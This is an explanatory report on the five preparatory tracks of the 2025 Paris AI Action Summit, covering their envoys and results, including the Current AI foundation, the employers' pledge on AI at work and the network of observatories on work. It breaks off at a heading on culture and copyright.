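# The leaders of the five preparatory tracks of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit and what their tracks produced

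## How France set up five tracks and chose their leaders, 2024 to early 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Heads of state and government attended, along with company chiefs, researchers and civil society organisations. French officials had divided the preparatory work into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global AI governance. A "thematic envoy" led each track. Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive whom President Emmanuel Macron had appointed special envoy for the summit, led the overall preparation.

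### From safety to "action"

The Paris summit was the third in a series. The United Kingdom held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The British meeting concentrated on "frontier" systems, the most capable of the day, and on the danger that people would misuse them or lose control of them. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration there calling for safe, human-centric and trustworthy AI, Modern Ghana reported. In Seoul, sixteen companies voluntarily committed to identifying and managing the risks of their own systems.

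France inherited the safety label, and parts of its administration kept using it for some months. The French Ministry of the Economy's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024* (2024) lent a part-time budget adviser to the secretariat of a summit on the "sécurité" of AI, a word that covers both safety and security. On 19 July, in Washington, Bouverot called the same event the AI Action Summit. Explaining the name in a podcast, the Washington AI Network's *Episode 25* (2024), she said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from taking the initiative. She also thought that a third summit had to produce something more concrete than another round of voluntary commitments.

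The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that July that France had given less priority to the risks discussed at Bletchley in order to promote its own vision of AI governance. Tech Policy Press reported that people who work on AI safety were concerned about the change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said shortly before the summit that this community saw safety as downgraded. French officials did not really dispute the shift. The French Foreign Ministry wrote in a May 2025 memo, *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), that France had tried to widen the subject beyond risks.

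Safety was still part of the track on trust, but Bouverot had narrowed what that track could aim for before most of the work began. She told the Washington AI Network that, on the technical testing of models, France wanted to review what companies had already agreed to and did not think there should be further voluntary commitments. She preferred technical standards, with companies publishing how well they met them.

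### The special envoy

Macron gave Bouverot the job in March 2024, according to a summit guide by AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association. She had just finished co-chairing the government's Artificial Intelligence Commission with the economist Philippe Aghion. Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, had announced the commission in September 2023. It gave Macron its report on 13 March 2024, with 25 proposals for making France a major player in AI, according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*.

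Bouverot had spent most of her career in industry. She worked for her first twenty years at the telecommunications company Orange, then became director general of GSMA, the world association of mobile operators, and later chief executive of Morpho, a digital identity company, according to the World Economic Forum's *Anne Bouverot*. She holds a doctorate in computer science and chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, a leading Paris university. In 2017 she co-founded Fondation Abeona, which works on the effects of AI on society, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Anne Bouverot*. The role of special envoy was unpaid. She kept it after the summit, and the Tokyo Forum's *Anne BOUVEROT* lists her in 2026 as Macron's special envoy for artificial intelligence.

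Her account of the summit's purpose shifted somewhat over the seven months before it opened. In the July 2024 podcast she said the main result would be public interest AI, meaning help with computing power, data and practical training for countries in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and parts of Europe that lacked their own AI industry. She expected most jobs to change and fewer to vanish. On work, she wanted only for countries to share good practice, such as Germany's habit of discussing new technology with the unions, because labour relations differ so much between countries.

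She put the national interest more openly when she appeared before the foreign affairs committee of the French National Assembly on 5 February 2025. According to the transcript (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025), she told members that the summit had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, and that France was betting on open-source software and its own talent. She also wanted to clarify which bodies should lead on which aspects of AI. She promised two concrete initiatives, a coalition for sustainable AI and a foundation for public interest AI, of which only the foundation corresponded to a track.

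### The five envoys and their contact groups

The fullest official description of the tracks is in the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. A copy is on the document-sharing site Relayto, and IEU Monitoring (2025), a news service on European affairs, reprinted part of it on 7 February 2025, citing the Élysée, the French presidency. The kit names the five envoys and their tracks but does not explain why the organisers chose them. Their job was to coordinate "contact groups", in which governments, companies, researchers and civil society bodies from many countries worked together on one track.

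The table sets out the task that the organisers described for each track and the participation they reported.

| Thematic envoy | Track | Stated task | Reported participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Tisné | Public interest AI | Create a global platform to incubate AI for the public interest, with shared data, open models and citizen participation | A contact group of more than 200 people |
| Sana de Courcelles | Future of work | Promote socially responsible AI through talks between employers and workers; link existing bodies into a network of observatories | Almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, unions, academia and business |
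| Roxanne Varza | Innovation and culture | Spread useful AI and find out what helps AI industries grow; defend copyright, payment for creators and reliable information | More than 150 organisations in 20 countries consulted |
| Guillaume Poupard | Trust in AI | Develop open technical tools and common standards for safety and security; address cyber risks, malicious use and manipulated information | More than 20 states, the European Commission, major international organisations, some 50 civil society bodies and around 30 companies |
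| Henri Verdier | Global AI governance | Clarify who does what internationally and design a shared framework out of existing initiatives | 70 partners: states, international organisations, businesses and civil society |

The figures in the last column can't show which group was largest, because Tisné's counts individuals, while Poupard's and Verdier's count states and organisations, each of which could send several people. The figure for Varza's track is the hardest to interpret. It counts organisations whose needs and viewpoints were collected, which is a weaker tie than membership. In the press kit, it directly follows a sentence about making AI more sustainable, so it may describe a consultation on the environment rather than on innovation and culture in general.

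Official totals for the membership of the five contact groups also differ. The AI Action Summit's press kit gives more than 700, while the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), a web page first published in January 2025 and last updated in March 2026, gives more than 800. For the steering committee, the kit counts "some 40" countries and international institutions and the web page "some 30". These differences may only reflect counts made at different dates. The number 800 could also cause confusion because official accounts use it for other groups. In the press kit, Bouverot used it for the companies and civil society organisations that her team had consulted, and the ministry's memo of May 2025 used it for the researchers, entrepreneurs and creators who took part in events around the summit. "More than 700" is the safer figure for the contact groups, since both official totals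 are consistent with it.

### How the preparation ran

The contact groups started work in June 2024, according to a note from France to other EU governments, the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024). Under the method it describes, each thematic envoy worked with a contact group to prepare joint results, and the groups then submitted suggestions. Bouverot directed the preparation and reported regularly to an international steering committee. How often the groups met probably varied. Tisné's had met three times by the eve of the summit, according to the summit's press kit.

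The steering committee included governments from every continent, international organisations, and members from academia, business and civil society. It met five times and gave the groups what the organisers called "high-level guidelines". India sat on the committee and in all five contact groups, and co-chaired both the summit and the governance group. The European Commission and EU member states also took part in both the committee and the groups.

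While the envoys worked on the substance, a secretariat headed by Chloé Goupille handled the event's organisation and communication. Goupille was a career diplomat who had served at the Élysée as Macron's deputy Europe adviser from 2020 to 2023 and had helped to organise France's presidency of the Council of the EU, according to *Chloé Goupille*, a profile from the French chamber of commerce in Britain (CCFGB).

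Organisations outside the contact groups could take part in other ways. The organisers held five civil society meetings, which more than 500 organisations attended. Several institutions, including the French National Digital Council, the think tank The Future Society and the civic technology company Make.org, ran a public consultation with one part for written contributions and another for citizens. The organisers reported several thousand contributions, and the French Foreign Ministry later said 11,000 citizens took part online. Neither account links a particular summit result to what those citizens wrote, so the consultation's influence is hard to judge.

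Some of the best-publicised preparation took place alongside the tracks. About 100 affiliated events around the world were labelled "Road to the Summit". The Paris Peace Forum, which organises an annual conference on global governance, selected some 50 public interest projects from an open call. The Secretariat-General for Investment, a government investment office, organised 35 "AI Convergence challenges", competitions in which teams applied AI to practical problems. Clara Chappaz, then the junior minister for AI, said in a release from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research (2024) that the challenges were meant to show projects that use AI on questions of general interest. This purpose was close to the theme of Tisné's track, but the challenges had a different organiser.

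### What the envoys could decide

An envoy could convene people, choose which ideas to develop, look for partners and put proposals forward. The press kit describes the groups as "responsible for jointly building the Summit's outcomes", whereas France's note to its EU partners says they "submitted suggestions" for those outcomes. The second description fits events better, because neither document gives an envoy a budget or the authority to commit the French state, and other people made the decisions that required either.

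National governments decided whether to accept the summit's declaration, and work in the preparatory groups did not bind them to do so. Shortly before the meeting, a draft went round EU governments as a restricted document, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which still had "XX" in place of the number of participating countries. Chappaz told the National Assembly on 18 March 2025 that the United Kingdom had been heavily involved in the preparation but had not signed, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025).

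Macron made the largest French announcements himself. He presented 109 billion euros of private investment in AI infrastructure in France and launched the third phase of the national AI strategy (Cour des comptes, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). The national audit office's report called the summit a success that had confirmed France's standing in international discussions of AI, but it was assessing French AI policy as a whole, so its judgement is little evidence of how the five tracks performed.

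Ministries also played a large part. The Foreign Ministry coordinated the rest of the government's contributions. The Ministry for the Ecological Transition started and ran the coalition for sustainable AI, one of the two initiatives Bouverot had promised to the National Assembly. After the summit, ministries took over much of the follow-up. For example, in its memo, the Foreign Ministry assigns the results on the future of work to the Labour Ministry, and sustainable AI to the Ministry for the Ecological Transition.

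### The "Paris actions for AI"

In November 2024 France told its EU partners what results it wanted from the groups, under the headings science, solutions and standards. Examples included studies of how AI affects work and children's development, open-source tools against cyberattacks and disinformation, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. The Council of the European Union note that set out these plans also listed three priorities that might become the summit's main results: a global platform to help all countries build AI capacity, more environmentally sustainable AI, and clearer and more inclusive global governance.

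Those priorities remained almost unchanged. In a May 2025 memo, the French Foreign Ministry counted about 60 results and grouped them as the "Paris actions for AI" under three aims. The first was to give everyone the means to use AI, for which the ministry cited the example of Current AI, the public interest foundation. The second was sustainable AI, for which it cited the environmental coalition. The third was international governance, for which it cited a ministerial meeting of the intergovernmental Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence and a map of the bodies and needs involved in governing AI.

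The memo does not list all 60 beyond these examples. The Élysée published announcements on separate web pages, and the *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, links to some of them. The official total is therefore difficult to check. It also cannot measure what the envoys achieved, because it combines their groups' work with initiatives that ministries led, and because the three aims do not match the five tracks. Work, culture and trust have no heading of their own.

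## Public interest AI: Martin Tisné and the creation of Current AI

The public interest AI track led to a new organisation, Current AI. Governments, companies and foundations launched it at the summit on 11 February 2025 with commitments of $400 million. Public interest AI means data, tools and models that people build and share for public benefit rather than mainly for profit. Martin Tisné, the thematic envoy for the track, founded Current AI and chairs its board.

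### Tisné's career

Tisné had spent more than fifteen years setting up coalitions of governments, donors and campaigners, mostly to make governments more open. He founded the Open Government Partnership with the Obama White House and helped it grow to more than 70 countries, according to *Martin Tisné* (Silicon Flatirons). He also initiated the International Open Data Charter and co-founded Publish What You Fund, which campaigns for transparency in foreign aid, and Integrity Watch Afghanistan, an anti-corruption organisation. He ran a collaborative of the world's largest donors to open government before joining Luminate, a philanthropic organisation where he became vice president.

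Tisné became chief executive of the AI Collaborative in November 2023, according to the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques. The AI Collaborative is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. It aims to help regulate AI on democratic principles and give the public a voice in that regulation, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Martin Tisné*. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog that tracks American non-profits, says the AI Collaborative started with $30 million from the Omidyar Network.

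Like these earlier projects, Current AI has a charter for governments, a pool of donors and a strong interest in open data.

### The track's diagnosis

The track was based on the view that a few firms held most of the control over AI. Projects with a public purpose were scattered and had too little data. To remedy this, Tisné's contact group worked from June 2024 on a shared platform to support them.

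Tisné explained the reasoning to Fortune's AI editor just before the launch. He thought the bottleneck for public goods in AI was data, not computing power (Kahn, 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). Much of the data a developer would need for a model that helps cure cancer or helps citizens analyse government policy isn't on the internet. Governments often hold such data but make it hard to reach, and they could create other datasets that companies cannot. Tisné added that they would have to do so securely and protect privacy.

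He also favoured small models for specific uses. They need less energy, and developers can check them more easily for bias. He thought the market "could go either way", towards concentration in a few firms with proprietary models or towards wide access through open ones.

Not everyone involved put data first. In his launch statement, Macron promised partners access to "data, infrastructures and computing power", and Bouverot had listed computing power among the things that countries without an AI industry needed. The two views are easier to reconcile when the size of the model is considered. A team building a small medical model for one country is probably limited by a lack of records before a lack of chips, while a team competing with the largest general models needs enormous amounts of both data and computing power. Tisné's claim therefore holds best for the modest, specialised systems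 he wanted to fund, and it explains less well why a few companies dominate.

The roughly 50 projects that the Paris Peace Forum chose from its open call illustrated that useful work was under way in many places. The Forum's selection was separate from Current AI's grants, and Current AI did not promise the projects any funding in its launch announcement.

### Partners, purposes and legal form

The MacArthur Foundation's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), gives the most detailed account of the founding arrangements. It lists seven "core partners": the French government, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce and three American foundations (Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern). Below them it lists five "supporters", including the model-sharing company Hugging Face and the Japanese start-up Sakana AI. Kahn inferred from the two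 labels that the supporters had committed less money.

Current AI was to spend its money in three areas:

- **Data:** wider access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education.
- **Openness:** open standards and open-source tools that others can adapt.
- **Accountability:** auditing, transparency and public engagement, along with ways to measure AI's social and environmental effects.

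Eleven industry figures signed an open letter in support. They included Arthur Mensch of the French model developer Mistral, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Fidji Simo, who then ran the delivery company Instacart and sat on OpenAI's board.

Governments also signed a charter on public interest AI. According to the launch release, they pledged to develop inclusive AI that serves diverse communities, while promoting national innovation and international cooperation. Almost any government could accept a pledge this broad, and the release includes no national funding amounts or deadlines for it.

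Accounts differ on the number of governments. The text of the release mentions eight, but it lists nine country partners: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Kahn counted France plus eight others, which resolves the discrepancy. The list does not support a count of ten, unless that figure refers to signatories of the charter rather than partners of the organisation.

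Sources also disagree about what kind of body Current AI is. Officials and journalists have called it a foundation, a partnership and a non-profit, while the Groupe d'études géopolitiques calls it an association. If the think tank means the term in its French legal sense, it is describing a non-profit grouping of members, whereas a foundation rests on assets that donors have given up irrevocably. "Association" fits what is known about Current AI's funding better than "foundation" does.

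### What the $400 million is

The safest term for the $400 million is "commitments", which The Next Web uses in *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, because funders have promised the money and it may arrive over several years. Kahn called it an "initial endowment", which is not quite accurate. An endowment is capital that an institution invests so that it can live on the returns, which would be $20 million a year at a typical payout of 5 per cent. The MacArthur Foundation's term, "investment", is not quite accurate either, because an investment normally seeks a return. "They're not investors, they're funders," Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, said of the backers in a TechCrunch interview quoted in the same article.

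The French state contributed €100 million, according to The Next Web. That was a little over $100 million at the February 2025 exchange rate, or about a quarter of the initial sum. The total is in dollars and the French share is in euros, which may explain why the two currencies get mixed up. The launch release does not include the other core partners' individual shares.

| Measure | Amount | Date |
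|---|---|---|
| Fundraising target | $2.5 billion over five years | February 2025 |
| Commitments at launch | $400 million | February 2025 |
| Commitments later | "Over" $400 million | July 2025 and July 2026 |
| Money received | No total in the announcements | – |
| First grants | $3.2 million to four organisations | June 2026 |

Current AI aims to raise "a total of" $2.5 billion, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, so the target includes the initial sum. In July 2026, seventeen months into the five years, publicly reported commitments were still just above $400 million, or 16 per cent of the target. Current AI would have to raise nearly $600 million a year from then on to reach the target by February 2030.

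Grants have moved even more slowly. The first round totalled $3.2 million, or 0.8 per cent of the $400 million committed. If Current AI spent the $400 million evenly over five years, $3.2 million would cover about two weeks. Humanity AI, an American pooled fund with similar aims, gave $8 million to its first grantees in May 2026 and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

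The $3.2 million figure covers grants and excludes Current AI's spending on staff and product development. The comparison therefore shows only that very little money had reached outside organisations sixteen months after the launch.

### A slow start, then a change of direction

Building the organisation caused part of the delay. In social media posts, Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee on 13 May, a closer partnership with Morocco on 2 July and the search for its first chief executive on 16 July. Bdeir took the post in January 2026, eleven months after the launch. She is a Lebanese engineer who founded littleBits, which made electronic building blocks for children, and later led AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

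In *Open Source Is Mischief*, Graham reports that Bdeir describes her strategy as "fund, build, bridge". Current AI gives grants, builds technology with partners, and connects separate projects so that they become a movement. She wants to assemble a full public interest "stack", every layer of an AI system from the hardware to the applications. This is considerably more ambitious than the fund Tisné described in 2025, which was to make grants for datasets, small models, open-source tools and audits. Bdeir acknowledged that Current AI is awkward to run because it is at once a technology company, a philanthropy and something like a government body.

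Bdeir's first grant programme, Culture Preservation, grew partly out of her irritation with an image generator. Two years earlier she had asked it for a flyer for an iftar, the meal that ends a day's fast in Ramadan, and the picture showed small, nearly empty plates, orange hummus and no water. Bdeir blamed training images that reflect Western ideas of the Arab world. The programme's four grantees work in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon territory it comes from, and tools for auditing AI systems.

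#### The device made with Bhashini

Current AI's first joint product was a handheld device made with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology unit. Engineers from both organisations demonstrated a prototype on 20 February 2026, during India's AI summit, and Tisné and Bouverot took part in the same session. Bdeir said the team had built it in about six weeks, according to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026).

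The prototype works offline in at least 22 languages. In the main application, meant for people with impaired vision, the user takes a photograph and asks a question aloud. The device turns the speech into text and translates it into English. A language model uses the photograph to answer, and the device translates the answer back and reads it aloud. At the demonstration, the device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar on a table.

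Shalindra Pal Singh, a manager at Bhashini, said that his team had compressed the models to fit the device without losing accuracy. The few questions asked on stage aren't enough to confirm that. The design may also fall short of Current AI's own aims, because the language model receives every question in English. The device gives people access in their own language, but its answers may keep the cultural slant that Bdeir objects to. Translation alone, for example, would not have corrected the iftar picture.

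The partners released the device, which The Next Web calls Suno Sutra, as an open-source design for others to develop. Bhashini committed $110,000 to a competition for developers who want to adapt it.

#### Alpha Chat and the Gap Map

In July 2026 Current AI launched the open-source chatbot Alpha Chat in Geneva. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks, The Next Web reported. Each contributed a part, such as a model, safety tools or computing power. Current AI also agreed with Sakana AI to develop an open stack for Japanese and for communities in the Global South that the large models neglect.

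By the end of October, a project called AI Potluck had published a second version of a product named Alpha, under the title *Make AI Yours*. The project aims to build an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components, according to its *AI built and owned by the public*. Alpha is probably the successor to Alpha Chat, since the name and method both match. By November, Current AI had a chief technology officer, Joshua Tan, who held the same title at an organisation called Public AI, according to InnovateUS's *What is Public and Democratic AI and Why it Matters* (2026).

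Current AI's Gap Map, an index of open-source AI also released in July 2026, bears more directly on the track's original diagnosis. According to Willison's *Open Source AI Gap Map* (2026), the first version describes 421 products from 228 organisations: 266 software tools and libraries, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware products. Another 24,400 items have not yet been classified. The field is scattered, and the small number of datasets is what one would expect if Tisné was right about data, although Current AI's choice of what to describe first may have affected the proportions.

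### Tisné's overlapping roles

Tisné led the track that designed Current AI, an official role in the French presidency's summit. He then founded the organisation, which received €100 million from the French state, and he now chairs its board. He also runs the AI Collaborative, a private philanthropy that is one of Current AI's core funders.

All of this was public. Kahn gave both of Tisné's titles in a single sentence the day before the launch and did not present the combination as a problem. InfluenceWatch places the AI Collaborative in what it calls a "left-of-center" network, but that is a comment on politics, not an accusation of self-dealing. There is also no sign that Tisné's philanthropy profited, since it was paying into Current AI.

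The more reasonable concern is that an envoy who already has a funder behind him may favour the solution that funder prefers, and that other members of a contact group may find it hard to argue for a different one. Tisné knew donor collaboratives best, and the track produced something close to one. The best protection would be published rules on conflicts of interest and a board that can overrule its chair. Hiring a chief executive from outside was a step in that direction, because she now runs the organisation instead of Tisné.

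A related difficulty is that Google helps fund Current AI, which exists partly because a few companies, including Google, control so much of AI. Bdeir's reply that the backers are funders and not investors addresses the question of profit, but not the possibility that Current AI will avoid projects that might seriously harm a funder's business.

### Whether the fund can offset private concentration

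Current AI cannot match private spending. The €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure that Macron presented at the same summit was about 280 times Current AI's initial commitments and 45 times its five-year target. The comparison is rough, because data centres and datasets are different purchases, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

When TechCrunch asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm." This is convincing for some of the grants. Companies have had little commercial reason to collect good data in many small African languages, and a modest grant can pay for a dataset that would not otherwise exist. Anyone can then use it at almost no extra cost.

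Yet her reply is hard to reconcile with the case for founding Current AI. According to Digital Watch, she had argued in February 2026 that the dominant companies were so large that a real alternative needed an equally ambitious joint effort. A target of $2.5 billion makes sense only if one accepts that argument.

Open data can also work against the goal of spreading power, because the largest companies can use any new dataset too, and they have the computing power and customers to gain most from it. Speakers of the language would get better products, but the market would stay as concentrated as before. Communities can prevent this by keeping their data to themselves, as the Amazon project does, but then fewer outsiders can build on it. Bdeir accepts that none of the grantees has fully resolved who owns the data.

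The full stack faces stiffer competition. Large companies give away their own models to win market share, and The Next Web considers it an open question whether a non-profit can outdo them. Current AI keeps its costs down by combining parts that others have already made, which also leaves it dependent on their makers. The prototype shown in India ran on a processor from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, though the prototype's lead engineer, Andrew Tergis, said the software could run on other hardware. Alpha Chat will need computing power for as long as people use it, so it will depend on someone paying for that long after the launch.

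Current AI could have a much larger effect if it changed how governments spend, because public budgets for software and computing are far bigger than any philanthropic fund. Even a small shift in those budgets towards open systems would outweigh Current AI's own grants. Tisné told Computer Weekly that he wanted a financial vehicle that would serve as "a North Star for public financing". He had argued to Kahn that countries other than the United States and China were "more in the same boat" than they thought. Bdeir now makes a similar case to governments worried about relying on American technology, presenting openness as a source of resilience and sovereignty. The clearest early evidence of a shift in public spending would be new money from the eight governments that joined France at the launch, but total commitments had barely moved by July 2026.

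## Future of work, innovation and culture: Sana de Courcelles and Roxanne Varza

Sana de Courcelles's track on the future of work led to a voluntary pledge by employers and an international network of observatories that study how AI affects jobs. Roxanne Varza's track on innovation and culture had a wider remit, but it is hard to identify a result that was clearly its own. Ministries ran the most visible initiatives in its field, a cultural weekend and a coalition for sustainable AI. Unlike Tisné's track, neither created an organisation with its own funding.

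### Sana de Courcelles

De Courcelles came from public administration, not from labour relations or the technology industry. She is executive director of the School of Public Affairs at Sciences Po, a Paris social sciences university, according to *Sana De Courcelles*, an undated profile on the online course platform Coursera. She is also an affiliated professor there in state reform and health. Earlier she was parliamentary adviser to the head of a government investment office, a public sector consultant at Capgemini and an official at the World Health Organization.

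The profile is undated, so it does not establish whether she was running the school while she prepared the summit. It is also unclear what she has done since. One of Sciences Po's research hubs helped organise the public consultation, and the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* lists the university among the organisations that endorsed it.

In the summit's press kit, de Courcelles wrote that AI could become an ally if people worked together to reconcile productivity with wellbeing at work. However, it was mainly the Labour Ministry that presented the work publicly. De Courcelles is not listed as a speaker at the ministry's conference on AI and work during the summit, or at the one it held a year later.

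### The employers' pledge

More than 70 employers signed the Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work during the summit, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). The French Labour Ministry's programme for its 10 February conference, *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2025), set aside half an hour for statements supporting the pledge. The pledge matches a stated aim of de Courcelles's track, to persuade businesses to make social commitments on AI, although its text does not mention her or the track.

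The companies committed themselves to six objectives, set out in the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025):

1. Social dialogue: promote talks with worker representatives, including collective bargaining, when deciding whether to adopt AI, how to deploy it and how to assess it.
2. Human capital: invest in training, and help workers whose skills no longer match their jobs.
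3. Safety, health, autonomy and dignity: use AI to prevent injuries and improve jobs, and address its risks, including risks to mental health.
4. Non-discrimination: ensure that AI "eliminates biases in recruitment" and does not exclude under-represented groups.
5. Privacy: respect the rights of workers and job applicants when collecting their data, and protect workers from the misuse of digital surveillance.
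6. Productivity and inclusiveness: spread the benefits of AI across companies and supply chains, and require AI suppliers to respect labour standards for the people who prepare their data.

Most of the verbs in the full text are vague, such as "promote", "support" and "foster", so an employer could reasonably argue that it had promoted social dialogue by holding a few meetings. The fourth objective, by contrast, is too strict if taken literally, because no employer can guarantee recruitment software without any bias.

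The sixth objective contains the most concrete commitment, which includes living wages and safe workplaces for people who do "data enrichment", the labelling and cleaning of data used to train AI. A large company could write those terms into its contracts with AI suppliers, and an auditor could check compliance.

The pledge has no penalties and no procedure for complaints. Companies promised nothing about redundancies, although UNI Global Union presented the text as part of a push for AI that supports workers "rather than displacing them". The ministry's English copy has a placeholder where the signatories' logos should be, so it does not identify them.

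UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, nevertheless welcomed the pledge. Its general secretary, Christy Hoffman, who spoke at the summit, said it complements regulation but does not replace it. She wanted unions and employers to use it to expand collective bargaining for workers whose jobs AI changes and for those in its data supply chain. She also wanted more spending on training.

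This argument for a weak document is reasonable, because a union can quote a signed commitment in negotiations even when no court will enforce it. How much that helps probably depends on the country. French employers already have to consult their works councils before introducing new technology, so the pledge adds little to their duties at home. It could matter more for their subsidiaries and suppliers in countries where workers have no right to be consulted.

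### The missing measurements

The signatories agreed to develop a way to measure their own progress. To help them, an international working group was to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025. The wording on results was less firm. Companies' first self-assessments "can be consolidated" and presented as the pledge's collective impact at the 2026 G7 summit in France.

It is unclear whether the working group delivered its list. The Labour Ministry's anniversary conference on 11 February 2026, five months after the deadline, would have been a natural place to present it. The programme (French Ministry of Labour's *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2026)) includes an hour on responsible AI in companies, with speakers from the energy company EDF and the equipment maker Schneider Electric, among others, but does not mention the pledge or any indicators. A speaker may still have raised them,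 but unlike the year before, the pledge had no separate slot.

It is also unclear whether anyone presented collective results to the G7. When the G7 leaders met at Évian in 2026, their programme for 17 June included a working lunch with business leaders on the "safe, fast and efficient deployment" of AI, according to the G7 Information Centre's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026). A report on the pledge would have suited that subject, but the guest list doesn't show whether the G7 leaders received one.

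The G7 had already agreed an action plan on AI and work in 2024, and its leaders decided in 2025 to take it further, according to the Government of Canada's *Compendium of best practices for a human-centered development*. The plan covers skills, privacy, discrimination, health and safety, and social dialogue, which are nearly the same subjects as the pledge. Gilbert Houngbo, head of the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), drew on the plan in an article for the Évian summit (Houngbo, in *Ensuring decent work in the age of artificial intelligence*). The overlap may have weakened the case for a separate set of company indicators. Without such indicators, though, outsiders cannot tell whether signatories treat their workers differently from employers that never signed.

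### The network of observatories

The second result on work, the Collaborative Network of AI Observatories on the Future of Work, was launched at the summit. It has lasted better than the first, and its link to de Courcelles is clearer because connecting existing observatories was part of her track's stated task.

The network is a voluntary forum for publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profit organisations. They track the effects of AI and of algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate people's work. *AI@Work Labs* (Kumar, 2026) describes three aims: closer collaboration between observatories, more compatible research methods, and fairer access to the opportunities AI creates. Compatible methods may be the most useful aim, because governments cannot compare surveys with different questions about different kinds of AI.

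Fredrickson writes in *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* that the ILO leads the network jointly with France and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but Kumar names only the ILO and the OECD as its operators. They can both be right if the two organisations run the network from day to day and France is a political sponsor.

The anniversary conference gives some idea of who takes part. Organisers asked an ILO official to review the network's first year, and scheduled speakers from the German, Italian and Brazilian labour ministries to present their observatories' work. They also invited Mary Jones, director of AI strategy and preparedness at the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. One of her colleagues had been on the programme for the ministry's 2025 conference, to present an international survey of workers. The United Kingdom had refused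 to sign the summit's declaration a year earlier, but the British and French governments evidently still planned to exchange research on work.

#### The AI@Work Labs

One member of the network, the AI@Work Labs, is itself a network. Led by the French computer science institute Inria, it studies how people use AI in actual workplaces. Kumar, who manages the project at Inria, contrasts this with the larger network's mostly statistical and "top-down" approach. The labs aim to include workers below management level. Kumar thinks debates about AI tend to neglect these workers' views.

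The network began with five "pioneer" labs:

| Lab | Country | Created | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvia | Canada | 2018 | Quebec's public research funds |
| Institute for the Future of Work | United Kingdom | 2019 | Foundations, government departments and public research funding |
| LaborIA | France | November 2021 | Labour Ministry and Inria |
| AI Institute of LNCC | Brazil | December 2023 | Science ministry |
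| AI Social Impact Lab | Poland | Early 2025 | Digital ministry, through the research institute NASK |

Kumar dates the labs' involvement from February 2024, which cannot be right for all five because the Polish lab did not exist yet. The year may be a misprint for 2025. A Canadian researcher represented Obvia at the network's launch in February 2025, according to a note from the Montreal research centre CIRANO (2025).

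The labs' first annual report, for 2025, is mainly a plan for research. Kumar reviewed studies published since 2021 and surveyed the five labs about their interests, which overlapped on job quality, skills and AI governance. She found that existing research on employees concentrates on how individuals react to AI at one moment, such as whether they trust it or find it stressful. It offers much less evidence on how jobs change over several years, or how an organisation's culture and balance of power affect the outcome. The labs are well placed to fill that gap, but they will need some common questions if their local case studies are to support broader conclusions.

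### Roxanne Varza and the spread of AI

Varza directed Station F, a large start-up campus that the telecommunications billionaire Xavier Niel opened in a former railway building in Paris in 2017. She had previously run Microsoft's start-up programmes in France and edited the French edition of the technology news site TechCrunch. Her experience was much more relevant to the innovation half of her track than to the culture half.

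On innovation, the organisers wanted to speed up the use of AI while giving countries "independent solutions", so that they did not depend solely on foreign suppliers. France also issued an international call, AI for Efficiency, for examples of businesses and public bodies using AI successfully, to reassure companies that were hesitant to adopt it.

According to the press kit, Varza's track also included a planned project to bring AI to more languages, countries and sectors and to make it easier for small innovators to enter the field. This closely resembles the purpose of Current AI, so the project may be the same one planned under Tisné's track, or a related one.

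Station F, Varza's campus, hosted the summit's business day on 11 February 2025, while heads of state met at the Grand Palais. According to the French Foreign Ministry, about 4,200 people from the AI business world attended, along with about 20 government representatives. Companies and investors discussed their latest products and the financing of AI. The event suited the aims of Varza's track, but neither the press kit nor the ministry's account names her as its organiser. The large attendance is poor evidence that more organisations later adopted AI, since most of the people there already worked with it.

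### Culture and copyright

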